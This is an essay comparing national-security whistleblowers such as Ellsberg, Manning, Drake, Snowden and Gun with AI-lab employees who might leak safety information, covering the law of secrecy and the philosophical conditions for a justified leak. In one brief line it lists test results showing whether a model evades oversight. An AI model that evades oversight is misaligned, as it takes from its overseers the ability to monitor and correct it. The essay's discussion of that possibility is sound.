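# National-security whistleblowers as precedents for disclosures from AI labs

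## Whistleblowing, leaking and two kinds of secrecy

National-security whistleblowers are people with access to state secrets who disclose them because they believe the public ought to know. The best-known American examples are Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret government history of the Vietnam War in 1971, and Edward Snowden, who gave journalists documents on mass surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2013. Some officials called them traitors, many other people called them patriots, and philosophers and lawyers have argued about them ever since.

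Employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a choice that looks similar. Some know things about the risks of their employer's models that outsiders don't, and have promised to keep quiet. Both people who think these employees should speak up and people who think they shouldn't cite Ellsberg and Snowden. What can we learn from the verdicts on those two men about AI company employees who disclose safety information without permission?

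People call the same act a leak, whistleblowing or espionage depending on whether they approve of it. They also use "secret" both for a document that a government has formally restricted and for one that a company would prefer to keep private.

### Leaks and whistleblowing

A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive or subject. An aide who slips a reporter next week's budget is leaking. Fasterling and Lewis, in *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech*, count political and commercial leaks meant to manipulate media coverage alongside leaks meant to expose wrongdoing.

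Whistleblowing is the intentional disclosure, by someone with privileged access, of an organisation's suspected illegal or unethical conduct. Unlike leaking, it requires suspected wrongdoing but doesn't require the person disclosing it to break a rule. A nurse who reports falsified records to a hospital regulator, as the law allows, has blown the whistle without leaking. Ellsberg and Snowden leaked, and those who think they exposed wrongdoing also consider them whistleblowers.

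The standard anatomy of the act comes from Peter Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*. Jubb named six elements, which the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, spells out as follows:

- **Act:** someone intentionally releases information.
- **Actor:** that person has, or used to have, privileged access to an organisation's information.
- **Subject:** the information concerns some wrongdoing that somebody is deliberately hiding.
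- **Target:** the accusation falls on an organisation.
- **Recipient:** the information goes to an outside body that might be able to put things right.
- **Outcome:** the information enters the public domain.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives a reporter an unpublished test result showing that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. This clearly has most of the elements of whistleblowing, but its subject is open to dispute because a dangerous capability is not in itself misconduct. If the company had assured customers or a regulator that the model could not do this, the engineer has exposed wrongdoing. If the company had said nothing and had no duty to disclose the capability, it is much less clear that this is whistleblowing, however much the public might want to know.

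Jubb meant the definition to be narrow. It covers only a public accusation, freely made to an outsider, and it treats disloyalty to the organisation as part of the act. *Whistleblowing: The Advantages of Self-Regulation*, a University of Waikato working paper, presents it alongside a looser definition that Near and Miceli offered in 1996. Under theirs, a whistleblower is a current or former member who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to anyone who may be able to act on them, so an employee who goes to the board or the compliance office also counts.

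The looser definition is more useful for AI companies, since Jubb's would exclude the internal reports that an employer is most likely to tolerate. The choice of definition also reflects a difference of outlook. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) divides philosophers into those who see whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience and those who see it as an ordinary duty by which an organisation corrects itself. Ellsberg and Snowden, whether regarded as heroes or villains, fit the first view.

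Fasterling and Lewis suggest two practical ways to tell a leaker from a whistleblower. The law in many countries protects whistleblowers in specified circumstances but seldom protects leakers, and leakers usually want to stay anonymous. Legal protection is a fairly good indication of how much risk a person runs, but anonymity is of little use here because both Ellsberg and Snowden publicly acknowledged what they did.

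### Corporate, public and government whistleblowing

Delmas divides whistleblowing into three kinds. Corporate whistleblowers disclose a company's alleged misconduct. Public whistleblowers make lawful revelations about the state, usually through internal channels. Government whistleblowers acquire classified information without authority and disclose it to outsiders, typically through the press. Other philosophers use different names for roughly this last kind. Boot (2018) calls it "classified public whistleblowing" in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, and Kumar and Santoro call it "political whistleblowing" in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*.

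Delmas argues that four of Jubb's elements don't help to separate these kinds. In every case an insider with privileged access reveals suspected misconduct and wants it exposed. The target doesn't separate them either, because public and government whistleblowers both accuse the state. The kinds differ in the act and the recipient. Corporate and public whistleblowers often stay within the law and usually report to the authorities, while government whistleblowers commit a crime and go to the public.

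Delmas admits that real cases are messier than this. Some public and corporate whistleblowers go to the press when their superiors don't respond and are not prosecuted, while others face criminal investigation even though they kept strictly to the proper channels.

An AI employee who gives confidential documents to a newspaper complicates this scheme further. This is corporate whistleblowing because the target is a company, but the employee also breaks a binding secrecy rule to inform the public, as Ellsberg and Snowden did. The comparison therefore comes readily to mind, but it needs checking because the AI employee may be breaking only a contract, not the criminal law.

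### Spies, informers and people who resign

Spies also pass on secrets without permission, but they pass them to a foreign power and don't want the public to find out. According to Delmas, traitors and spies aim to undermine the institutions a state uses to protect itself, while whistleblowers aim to challenge how the state uses its power.

American sentencing reflects some of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), unlawfully disclosing national-defence material carries up to ten years in prison, whereas passing it to someone the sender has reason to think is a foreign agent can bring a life sentence or, in certain circumstances, death. Both offences fall under the Espionage Act, the 1917 statute that prosecutors use against most people accused of leaking national-security documents, so a charge under the Act does not necessarily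 involve spying. The equivalent of a spy at an AI company would be an engineer who sold a model to a rival firm or a foreign government.

Informers trade an accusation for a personal benefit, such as a shorter sentence. But taking money doesn't by itself disqualify someone as a whistleblower. Delmas notes that under two American laws, the False Claims Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, whistleblowers receive a share of the money they help the government save.

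Jubb leaves motive out of the definition of whistleblowing. Kumar and Santoro consider motive when they ask whether a disclosure is justified, and propose weighing the harm the whistleblower risks against the advantage he or she expects. They concede that this gives awkward results when somebody acts out of pure self-interest and still brings criminals to justice. Jubb seems right, at least about the definition. An employee with a grudge may still be telling the truth about an accident, and outsiders can check whether a document shows wrongdoing but can mostly only guess why someone handed it over.

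Some people resign and issue a general warning, for example that the company is moving too fast or that its leaders don't take safety seriously. They make an accusation in public, and often suffer for it, but they release no confidential facts. There is therefore no leak, and in Jubb's terms the act of disclosure is missing. This keeps them within the rules, but it also means that outsiders can't verify the claim and have to decide how far to trust the speaker.

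### How a state keeps its secrets

The main American rules on state secrets come from a presidential order. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises classification from inside the National Archives.)

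Under the order, only designated officials can make the initial decision to classify information. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must concern a listed topic, such as military plans, intelligence sources or technology that bears on national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Expected damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. They may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment.

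To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (an agency's judgement that they are eligible), a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information for official work. Anyone with access who thinks a classification is wrong may challenge it, and the executive order on classification forbids retribution for doing so. Appeals go to a panel of senior officials, whose rulings bind every agency unless the president overturns them.

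This is a fair amount of protection against abuse on paper, but ISOO reports a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them there because an agency missed its deadline. The panel can decide only whether the information still needs protecting, not whether the programme it describes is a good idea or even legal.

The penalties for disclosure range from a reprimand to loss of clearance, dismissal and prison. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single law prohibits every unauthorised disclosure of classified information. Prosecutors rely on several statutes, including the Espionage Act, which covers information relating to the national defence and never mentions classification.

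### How a company keeps its secrets

A company protects its secrets by contract, because it cannot classify papers itself. New employees agree not to disclose confidential information, which the company's lawyers usually define broadly. Nobody has to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Ordinarily, employees cannot appeal to an outside panel and the company may use confidentiality to avoid embarrassment, although courts will refuse to enforce some clauses.

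The company can also use trade-secret law. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue for damages or ask a judge to forbid further disclosure. Stealing trade secrets can also be a federal crime, but prosecutors must generally show that the accused meant to benefit a foreign government or to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Someone who gives a reporter evidence of a safety failure and asks for nothing in return doesn't clearly meet either condition.

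Employees are more likely to face dismissal and the loss of money. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had violated its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). AI companies also pay staff partly in equity, which can be worth a fortune to an early employee of a successful company. Employees who leave normally forfeit the shares they have not yet earned through length of service, and some agreements put the rest at risk too.

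In principle, a state can keep fewer kinds of information secret than a company, which can make nearly everything it does confidential. But a state can imprison people for revealing its secrets, while a company mostly fires or sues them.

Both systems can apply to the same person, since some AI employees work on government contracts and hold clearances. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 also provides for a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An employee who learned classified details of that process would be much closer to Snowden's legal position than a colleague who had read only the company's own test reports.

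### What AI employees might disclose

"Frontier AI safety information" is a loose phrase. It can include at least the following, and the risks of publishing them are wildly different.

- **Incident reports** are accounts of things that went wrong, such as a model that damaged a customer's systems or an accident that the company kept quiet. An editor can usually remove the dangerous details and leave the story intact.
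- **Test results** are measurements of what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it helps with weapons or evades oversight. A summary is often enough to warn people. The full set of test questions and answers might itself be a manual.
- **Security weaknesses** are flaws through which outsiders could steal a model or get around its safeguards. The public has a strong interest in knowing that they exist, and so do thieves. Publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it may cause the very harm that the employee fears.
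- **Internal forecasts** are the company's private estimates of what its models will soon be able to do, and how dangerous they will be. These matter most when they contradict what executives say in public. They are also opinions and may be wrong.
- **Technical designs** are the methods and code behind a model. Competitors would love to have them, and most outsiders would learn little about safety from them.
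- **Model weights** are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Whoever has them, and enough computing power, can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and no one can recall them once they are out.

An argument for disclosing the first of these may not justify disclosing the last. It is hard to think of a warning that would require an employee to publish the weights.

### Legal and moral precedent

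People who call Ellsberg or Snowden a "precedent" may mean either of two things. The first is a legal precedent, a court's ruling on a point of law that other courts, normally the lower ones in the same system, must follow when the same point comes up again. If an appeals court interprets the Espionage Act, the judges below it must apply that interpretation in Espionage Act cases. A judge hearing an AI company's claim for breach of contract does not have to apply it, even if the former employee acted much as Ellsberg did and for similar reasons. Lawyers may still quote the earlier reasoning to try to persuade the judge.

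A moral precedent is a case that people have already judged and use to judge similar new ones, though it doesn't bind them. The new case has to resemble the old one in the features that led people to judge it as they did. Boot, for instance, gives three reasons why disclosing state secrets to the public is wrong unless something outweighs them: it breaks a promise, violates the duties of an official role, and disregards how a democracy has allocated power. An AI lab employee has also made a promise and also occupies a role. But no electorate gave the company its authority over its secrets, so the third reason is missing or at least much weaker.

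That doesn't automatically favour the employee, because a common defence of Snowden doesn't apply to private companies either. Many people excuse him because citizens are entitled to know what their government does in their name, but a private company acts only in its owners' name. Anyone who argues from Snowden to an AI employee therefore needs another reason why the public is entitled to the information, and the obvious candidate is that the public is in danger.

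## What Ellsberg, Snowden and others disclosed, and how

Ellsberg and Snowden, who leaked about forty years apart, picked their material differently, gave it to different people and made very different efforts to find an alternative to leaking first. Three other cases show how much disclosures vary. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), spent years complaining inside the system. Katharine Gun, a British translator, leaked one memo. Much of the evidence about how they did it comes either from the leakers or from officials who wanted to prosecute them, and the two sides don't always agree.

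### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

The Pentagon Papers were a Top Secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, about 7,000 pages long, commissioned by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. A team of 36 analysts, half of them serving officers, compiled it from the department's files, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007). Ellsberg had worked on Vietnam at the Pentagon and had access to a copy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. The pattern over many years mattered more to him than any single page. It showed officials who privately expected a stalemate escalating the war anyway and misleading the public about it.

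On 30 September 1969 Ellsberg told Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, that he was going to make the study public. The next evening he left his office with the first volumes in his briefcase, according to Famous Trials, an online archive of court cases. The two men did much of their photocopying at the office of Russo's girlfriend, Lynda Sinay, and Ellsberg's two children sometimes helped, according to *In Context*, a companion page to a POV television documentary. Prosecutors gave a more mundane account of how the copying began, saying in a 1973 trial statement that Ellsberg had told Sinay he was thinking of leaving RAND and wanted to take the material with him. He also told her that Senator Fulbright might like to see it, according to the statement, which is reproduced in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*.

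J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, began receiving the study that November, and Ellsberg hoped for public hearings. *Pentagon Papers*, an online excerpt from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets*, describes a meeting more than a year later at which Fulbright asked him whether it wasn't all just history. Fulbright had asked the Pentagon several times for an official copy without getting one. His aide Norvil Jones worried that if Fulbright published the papers without permission, the administration might stop sending the Senate any classified material. Jones suggested giving the papers to the *New York Times*.

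Ellsberg kept looking for a member of Congress to disclose the papers. He sounded out Senator Gaylord Nelson, decided that Nelson would never do anything so unconventional, and left without offering him the papers. Senator George McGovern was much more willing. He read Ellsberg the passage of the Constitution that bars anyone from questioning senators about what they say on the Senate floor, and said he would put the study on the record himself. He then asked for a week to think, and phoned a week later to say he couldn't do it. Senator Charles Mathias took a separate file of about 500 pages, but Ellsberg couldn't interest him in the Pentagon Papers. Representative Pete McCloskey also received copies of the Pentagon Papers but didn't disclose them.

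Ellsberg wanted the senators to publish the Pentagon Papers, rather than look into the matter quietly as they might with an ordinary complaint. They had a legal immunity that he didn't, and he thought the government might hesitate to prosecute him if a prominent senator was on his side.

Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, asked why he felt so sure that the senators were wrong about whether the papers were worth the risk. He answered that he couldn't be sure, but that he had read the documents and the senators hadn't. She then read some of the bombing memos herself and told him that he had to expose them. The decision got little other independent review.

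After the invasion of Laos in early 1971, Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan of the *Times*, but soon lost control of when the papers would be published. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan promised not to copy them and then secretly did. The first article appeared on 13 June. When a court temporarily stopped the *Times* from publishing more, Ellsberg, by then in hiding, got copies to the *Washington Post* and other newspapers. He also got a set to Senator Mike Gravel, who read from it at a subcommittee hearing two weeks after the first article, something Ellsberg had earlier wanted a senator to do. On 28 June Ellsberg went to the federal courthouse in Boston, where officers arrested him.

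Ellsberg withheld four volumes of the Pentagon Papers from the newspapers because they covered diplomatic negotiations, and he didn't want to disrupt peace talks or give anyone grounds for saying that he had.

### The nuclear papers he never published

While Ellsberg was copying the Vietnam study, he also copied thousands of documents from the 1950s and 1960s about American plans for nuclear war. He kept this secret until he revealed it in a book, according to Graff's review, *Daniel Ellsberg's Doomsday Machine* (2018). Undark reports that the documents included plans for general nuclear war that he had drafted for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the historian-run Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he regarded nuclear planning as the truly dangerous secret and the Vietnam papers as a first instalment. He released the Vietnam material first because the war was still going on.

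Ellsberg never released the second instalment, the nuclear papers. He gave them to his brother Harry, who buried them in his compost pile. Harry then worried that the FBI would come looking, which it did, and moved them to the town dump in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. The Concord Monitor recounts that a tropical storm that summer collapsed the slope where he had put them, and nobody has found them since.

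Ellsberg's lost papers matter to anyone who wants to use him as a precedent for disclosures about dangerous technology. They concerned weapons that still existed and plans that might still have been partly in force, whereas the papers he published were a history that ended in 1968. Nobody can tell which of the lost pages he would have released, what he would have cut, or whether an editor would have agreed to print them.

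### Manning and WikiLeaks

Manning deployed to Iraq in October 2009, at 21. Her job gave her access to databases of "significant activity" reports, the short logs in which units recorded attacks, firefights and casualties. She copied the full set for Iraq and Afghanistan onto a disc, at first only as a backup, she said, and took the data home on leave in January 2010.

Delmas points out that American law gives soldiers the right to communicate with members of Congress. Manning started with newspapers instead, according to the statement she read to her court-martial, which O'Brien (2013) transcribed in *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*. She phoned the *Washington Post* and spoke for about five minutes with a reporter who didn't seem to take her seriously. She left a message at the *New York Times* and heard nothing back. She considered visiting Politico,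 but a blizzard stopped her. On 3 February she began one of the largest leaks in American history by uploading the logs to WikiLeaks, a website that published leaked documents without identifying its sources.

Over the next few months she sent a good deal more:

- a diplomatic cable about Iceland's banking dispute with Britain and the Netherlands, which WikiLeaks published within hours
- a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two employees of the news agency Reuters
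- about 700 assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay
- a huge collection of State Department cables

Delmas puts the total at more than 750,000 documents, of which 250,000 were cables.

Of Manning's disclosures, the video looks most like ordinary whistleblowing. Reuters had requested it from the military under the Freedom of Information Act but hadn't received it. Manning planned to give it to Reuters' London office once she left Iraq, but changed her mind because WikiLeaks had published the Iceland cable so quickly.

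Manning said she acted on her own judgement, hoping to start a public debate about the wars. The Army's appeals court, in *United States v. Manning*, put more weight on WikiLeaks' role. The judges recounted that she searched government databases for items the site had asked its users to find, and that before downloading the detainee files she asked its leader, Julian Assange, whether they would be valuable. Both accounts can be true, but the court's makes it harder to see her as someone who stumbled on wrongdoing and reported it.

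Manning considered the harm her disclosures might cause. In a note sent with the war logs, she told WikiLeaks that she had already removed anything that identified sources, and suggested that it wait at least 90 days while it worked out how to release so much material. She believed the logs stopped being sensitive within two or three days of an event. The appeals court said the data she could access included the names of secret collaborators, code words and military tactics. She downloaded the cables in batches with Wget, a program that copies files automatically, and no one could have read a quarter of a million of them in a few weeks. After WikiLeaks asked for military email addresses, she also collected about 74,000 of them, though prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that she passed them on.

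Chelsea Manning didn't come forward herself. In May 2010 she confided in Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had met online, and he reported her to the authorities five days later. She first explained her actions publicly in 2013, when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges.

### Drake and the NSA's internal critics

Drake's case began around 2001, when the NSA chose an expensive surveillance system, Trailblazer, over ThinThread, a cheaper one that some of its own staff had built with privacy protections for Americans. Three of those staff, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, retired soon after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2002 they complained of waste to the Defense Department's inspector general. Drake, who still worked at the agency, supported their complaint as a witness. He also told his superiors and congressional investigators that he thought the agency's new domestic surveillance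 was illegal.

From 2006, Drake was in touch with a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun* who wrote about mismanagement at the NSA. Delmas leaves this out in describing all four men as having used only internal, lawful means. Drake wrote to the reporter anonymously, and acknowledged the contact when FBI agents searched his house in 2007. He has always maintained that he gave her nothing classified. The government alleged that he kept classified documents at home and drew on them for what he told her.

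Drake did more or less what people say a responsible insider should do, and went to the press only after about four years. Agents raided the homes of the other three, and then his a few months later. In his *Introductory Statement* to the European Parliament, Snowden (2014) named Drake, Binney and Wiebe, and said that colleagues had warned him not to complain in case he was treated the same way.

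### Snowden and his journalists

Snowden worked for the NSA as a contractor, mostly as a systems administrator in Hawaii. The first article based on his documents, published on 5 June 2013, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans every day. Later articles described PRISM, a programme for obtaining users' data from American internet companies, and "upstream" collection from the cables that carry internet traffic.

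The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) put the number of documents Snowden removed at about 1.5 million. According to the committee, news organisations had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of them by August 2016, which is fewer than 1,500. The number he gave to journalists lies between these figures, but the public version of the review doesn't settle it. Accounts of the leak's size differ partly because some count the documents he copied and others count those that the press used.

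Snowden gave his files to journalists instead of uploading them to a website. In December 2012 he contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald under the name "Cincinnatus", and the next month he contacted the film-maker Laura Poitras. Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* also received documents. Snowden told the European Parliament that many programmes remained undisclosed, and that he would let responsible journalists, in coordination with governments, decide which ones the public could safely learn about.

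This filter did limit what was published, and Manning's disclosures had nothing like it at the start. But it didn't limit what reporters received. Snowden gave them material that he didn't expect them to print and trusted them to guard it, whereas Ellsberg removed the volumes he thought too sensitive before any newspaper saw them.

Snowden's critics focus on the documents he took that had nothing to do with anyone's privacy. The House Intelligence Committee found that these were the vast majority, and that they concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes. He used automatic download tools, including Wget, that copied everything within reach. The committee also stressed that a Defense Department review had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned military capabilities.

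Some of the published stories were also about foreign operations. Snowden confirmed that his documents described operations against the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom, the banking network SWIFT and the United Nations. He argued that privacy is a human right, not a privilege of Americans, and said he had no objection to spying on specific targets for genuine reasons of national security. This is a reasonable defense of disclosing mass surveillance of foreigners, but it does little to explain why he needed to copy files about military capabilities.

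Snowden and the committee also disagree about whether anyone else received the documents. Snowden has said he shared the full cache with nobody and had no relationship with the Russian or Chinese government. The committee asserted that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence since arriving in Moscow, and quoted a Russian parliamentarian who said Snowden had shared intelligence. The committee blacked out most of its supporting evidence, so outsiders can't judge it.

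Snowden identified himself from a hotel in Hong Kong four days after the first article appeared. Two weeks later he flew to Moscow, and Russia granted him asylum that August.

### The dispute over Snowden's internal complaints

Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, none of whom acted on them. He also said in a television interview that the NSA had copies of emails in which he raised these concerns (Ferran, 2014). The NSA replied that it had found only one relevant email, which it released.

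In that email, dated 5 April 2013, Snowden asked the agency's lawyers about a training slide that seemed to give presidential executive orders the same rank as acts of Congress. He did not mention any surveillance programme or accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A lawyer confirmed that an executive order cannot override a statute and invited him to phone to discuss it, but he did not.

The agency's search was less thorough than it had implied. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* drew on more than 800 pages of internal records obtained through a lawsuit. Within hours of the release, officials learned of other contacts between Snowden and the compliance office. He had once gone to a training officer's desk, upset, to complain about trick questions in a test on surveillance law that he had failed. He had also helped to fix a document template. Five days after the release, a senior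 official apologised to the NSA's director for leaving him badly informed and admitted that nobody could be certain the list of contacts was complete.

VICE News thought all this seriously weakened the government's account, partly because an inspector general had found errors in the NSA's guidance on the same area of law. Cordero (2016), in *Vice. Snowden. Fantasy*, wrote that she had read the article three times and still couldn't find support for its headline. The documents support Cordero's view better. The NSA exaggerated how sure it was, but none of the newly discovered contacts was a complaint about surveillance.

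An NSA official conceded that Snowden might have raised concerns in conversations that nobody wrote down. Some co-workers told investigators that he had talked about the Constitution and internet privacy, though none remembered him objecting to a particular programme. Snowden declined to answer VICE News' detailed questions, and his lawyer explained that he didn't trust the agency's selective releases.

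The House committee sided firmly with the NSA, but its staff interviewed neither Snowden nor his colleagues, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. They relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. Snowden's supporters called the committee's conclusions biased, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee dated the visit about the test to June 2012, while the training officer remembered it as April 2013.

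The order of events is harder for Snowden to explain. According to the committee, he began his mass downloads in July 2012, a few weeks after he was reprimanded for arguing with managers by email. That was eight months before the congressional testimony on surveillance that he later described as his breaking point. He had been in touch with Greenwald for four months by the time he wrote to the lawyers. He may well have complained to colleagues before any of this, but the email isn't evidence that he tried official channels first.

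Snowden also argued that official channels were useless to him because, as a contractor, he had no legal protection from retaliation. The committee answered that a 1998 law let contractors take classified complaints to Congress and that a Defense Department regulation forbade reprisals. It conceded that the 1998 law does not explicitly ban reprisals. He could therefore have complained to Congress, but with rather weak assurances that he would not face retaliation.

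### Gun's memo

Katharine Gun was a Mandarin translator at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. She disclosed a request for surveillance, while the other leakers disclosed things that governments had already done or had been doing for years. On 31 January 2003, an NSA official, Frank Koza, emailed GCHQ to ask for help with a "surge" of eavesdropping on members of the United Nations Security Council. The United States and Britain wanted the council to back an invasion of Iraq, and the email singled out undecided countries such as Angola, Chile and Pakistan, whose votes might decide the outcome.

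Gun printed the email and, without first raising it inside GCHQ, gave it to a friend who knew journalists. It reached the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, which spent some weeks checking that it was genuine and published it on 2 March, when the council was still divided and the invasion was less than three weeks away. She had meant to stay anonymous, but she confessed to her manager within days of GCHQ starting to question staff, so there is little dispute about what she did.

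Gun disclosed a single page, which was easy to check, and she had read all of it. She also knew which decision she hoped to influence and roughly how long she had. An AI company employee who learns of a plan to release a dangerous model next month would be in much the same position. The comparison is imperfect because the eavesdropping was probably already under way when she read the email. But the vote and the war were still to come, and of the five cases hers comes closest to a warning made in time.

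### The five cases compared

| Case | What and how much | Recipients | Tried first | Held back | Came forward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, 1969–71 | Most of a 7,000-page history of the Vietnam War | Members of Congress, then newspapers | Fulbright, McGovern and others in Congress | Four diplomatic volumes; nuclear papers, later lost | Yes, after two weeks in hiding |
| Drake, 2002–07 | Complaints about waste and illegal surveillance | Superiors, inspector general, Congress, then one reporter | Internal channels, for about four years | Everything classified, by his account; the government disagreed | Only when the FBI searched his home |
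| Gun, 2003 | One email about planned eavesdropping | A friend, then the *Observer* | Nothing internal | Nothing else to hold back | Yes, within days, once GCHQ began asking |
| Manning, 2010 | More than 750,000 documents, by Delmas's count | WikiLeaks | Two newspapers | Source names in the war logs, by her account | No; Lamo reported her |
| Snowden, 2013 | About 1.5 million documents copied, by the government's count; under 1,500 published or cited by 2016 | Selected journalists | Disputed; no written complaint about surveillance has surfaced | Left to the journalists | Yes, four days after the first article, from abroad |

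## When breaking secrecy is justified

Philosophers who accept the same facts about Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden still disagree about whether they acted rightly, partly because they disagree about why leaking state secrets is wrong. Ellsberg and Manning had both promised to keep quiet, so if leaking is wrong because it breaks a promise, they committed the same wrong. But if it is wrong because of the harm it does, it matters a great deal that Ellsberg held back four volumes of the Pentagon Papers, while Manning sent a quarter of a million cables, too many for her to have read.

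### What is wrong with leaking

Delmas considers four possible answers to the question of when breaking secrecy is justified. She limits the discussion to basically democratic countries, where a leaker needs a justification. She thinks people living under a dictatorship don't owe it their silence, so Solzhenitsyn, for example, didn't need a justification for describing the Gulag.

The obvious objection to leaking is that it breaks a promise or a professional duty. Delmas replies that the force of a promise depends on what was promised. A gangster who promises his boss to keep quiet about a murder isn't morally bound to do so. Defenders of secrecy can make a stronger claim, based on the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that some duties are "exclusionary", meaning that they forbid a person to weigh them against other reasons at all. Delmas responds by citing the philosopher Kimberley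 Brownlee, who argues that the written rules of any office are rigid and general, so they will sometimes conflict with the moral responsibilities that give the office its point. Brownlee thinks the responsibilities should then come first. Delmas concedes that she hasn't argued for Brownlee's view herself. She relies mostly on the dismal history of people who followed the rules of their job without question.

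Another objection to breaking secrecy is that it is disloyal. But loyalty depends on motive. A patriot and a man who hates his country may both denounce the same war, and it would be odd to permit one and forbid the other. Delmas concludes that we should worry about disloyalty only when it leads someone to harm a state that deserves to survive, in which case the objection is really to the harm.

Harm is a more serious objection to leaking. Leakers may endanger particular people, national security or public trust. Delmas accepts this but doesn't think it rules out every leak, since leakers can remove names and governments often exaggerate the danger to security. Trust in government fell after the Pentagon Papers and the Snowden leaks, but she thinks trust is worth preserving only in institutions that deserve it.

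These replies establish less than Delmas wants. They show that broken promises and harm don't always make leaking wrong, but these could still be part of what is wrong with it, because a reason can count against an act and still be outweighed. Her own explanation of what is wrong with leaking also relies on a reason that can be outweighed.

She calls that explanation "political vigilantism". Ordinary vigilantes take over a job that the public has given to the police. Leakers, according to Delmas, cross the boundaries around state secrets in order to challenge how officials hold or use power. Her argument goes roughly like this:

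1. Citizens of a legitimate state have a moral duty to respect the way it allocates power.
2. The duty is strongest in a democracy, because there the citizens allocated the power together.
3. Democratic citizens have given officials the power to decide what stays secret, so anyone who leaks those secrets breaches the duty.
4. Officials damage the state's legitimacy when they hide serious wrongdoing, or hide policies that citizens ought to know about and debate.
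5. When they do that, the need to inform the public can override the duty, provided the leaker takes enough care.

Delmas sets three conditions for a justified leak. Under the subject condition, a leak must expose serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. Under the act condition, the leaker must first try lawful ways of informing the public, unless those would be useless. Under the harm condition, the leaker must limit the damage by choosing recipients carefully and editing the material.

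The subject condition doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. Manning's files included counts of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Delmas thinks these met the condition because the White House had denied having the figures, even though there was nothing wrong with counting the dead.

Delmas calls her three conditions *ceteris paribus* constraints, meaning that a leaker should meet each of them if other things are equal. Failing one counts against a leak but doesn't necessarily make it wrong, and meeting all three doesn't guarantee that it was right. This is realistic, since real leaks are messy, but it also means that two people could apply her theory to the same case, agree on every fact and reach opposite verdicts.

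### The leaker decides alone

In practice, the leaker decides that the public ought to know. But voters elect a government partly to make such decisions, and it can't publicly debate whether to keep something secret without revealing the secret. If any analyst may overrule the government whenever she thinks people ought to be told, the government isn't really making those decisions.

Delmas replies that past leakers exposed things that nearly everyone agrees the public should have known. She cites a television documentary according to which most of the NSA employees who knew about the domestic surveillance programme opposed it. She adds that the risk from a deluded leaker is "next to null" if the leaker also meets the act and harm conditions. Finally, she points out that the law in general claims to settle what people should do, yet we think people may sometimes judge for themselves whether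 to obey it.

The last of these is a good reply, but the others are much too optimistic. Leaks usually become famous because they exposed something important, so the famous ones are a poor guide to what the next leaker will do. A careful leaker can also be wrong. An analyst might expose a surveillance operation because she believes its targets are peaceful protesters, when they are in fact planning a bombing. Even if she had complained to her superiors, removed every name and picked a responsible newspaper, her leak would still ruin the operation.

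As Kumar and Santoro summarise his view, the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that leakers should defer to the government because they seldom know the constraints that led officials to choose secrecy and can't foresee everything a disclosure will set off. Kumar and Santoro answer that everybody who makes a hard choice lacks some of the facts, and that if leakers had to foresee every consequence, nobody could leak even proof of a crime. They would ask only that leakers disclose nothing they know to be false or can't support with adequate evidence.

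This seems right but incomplete. A document can prove that a programme exists without proving that it is wrong, and leakers usually have far better evidence that it exists.

Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, objects instead that Delmas never explains how to tell what citizens need to know from what should stay hidden, and that her appeal to democratic debate leads towards total transparency. That is a little unfair, since Delmas accepts that governments may keep military operations secret. Still, she gives only examples, and a worried employee would want a test for what should stay secret.

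### Stricter tests, and a duty to speak

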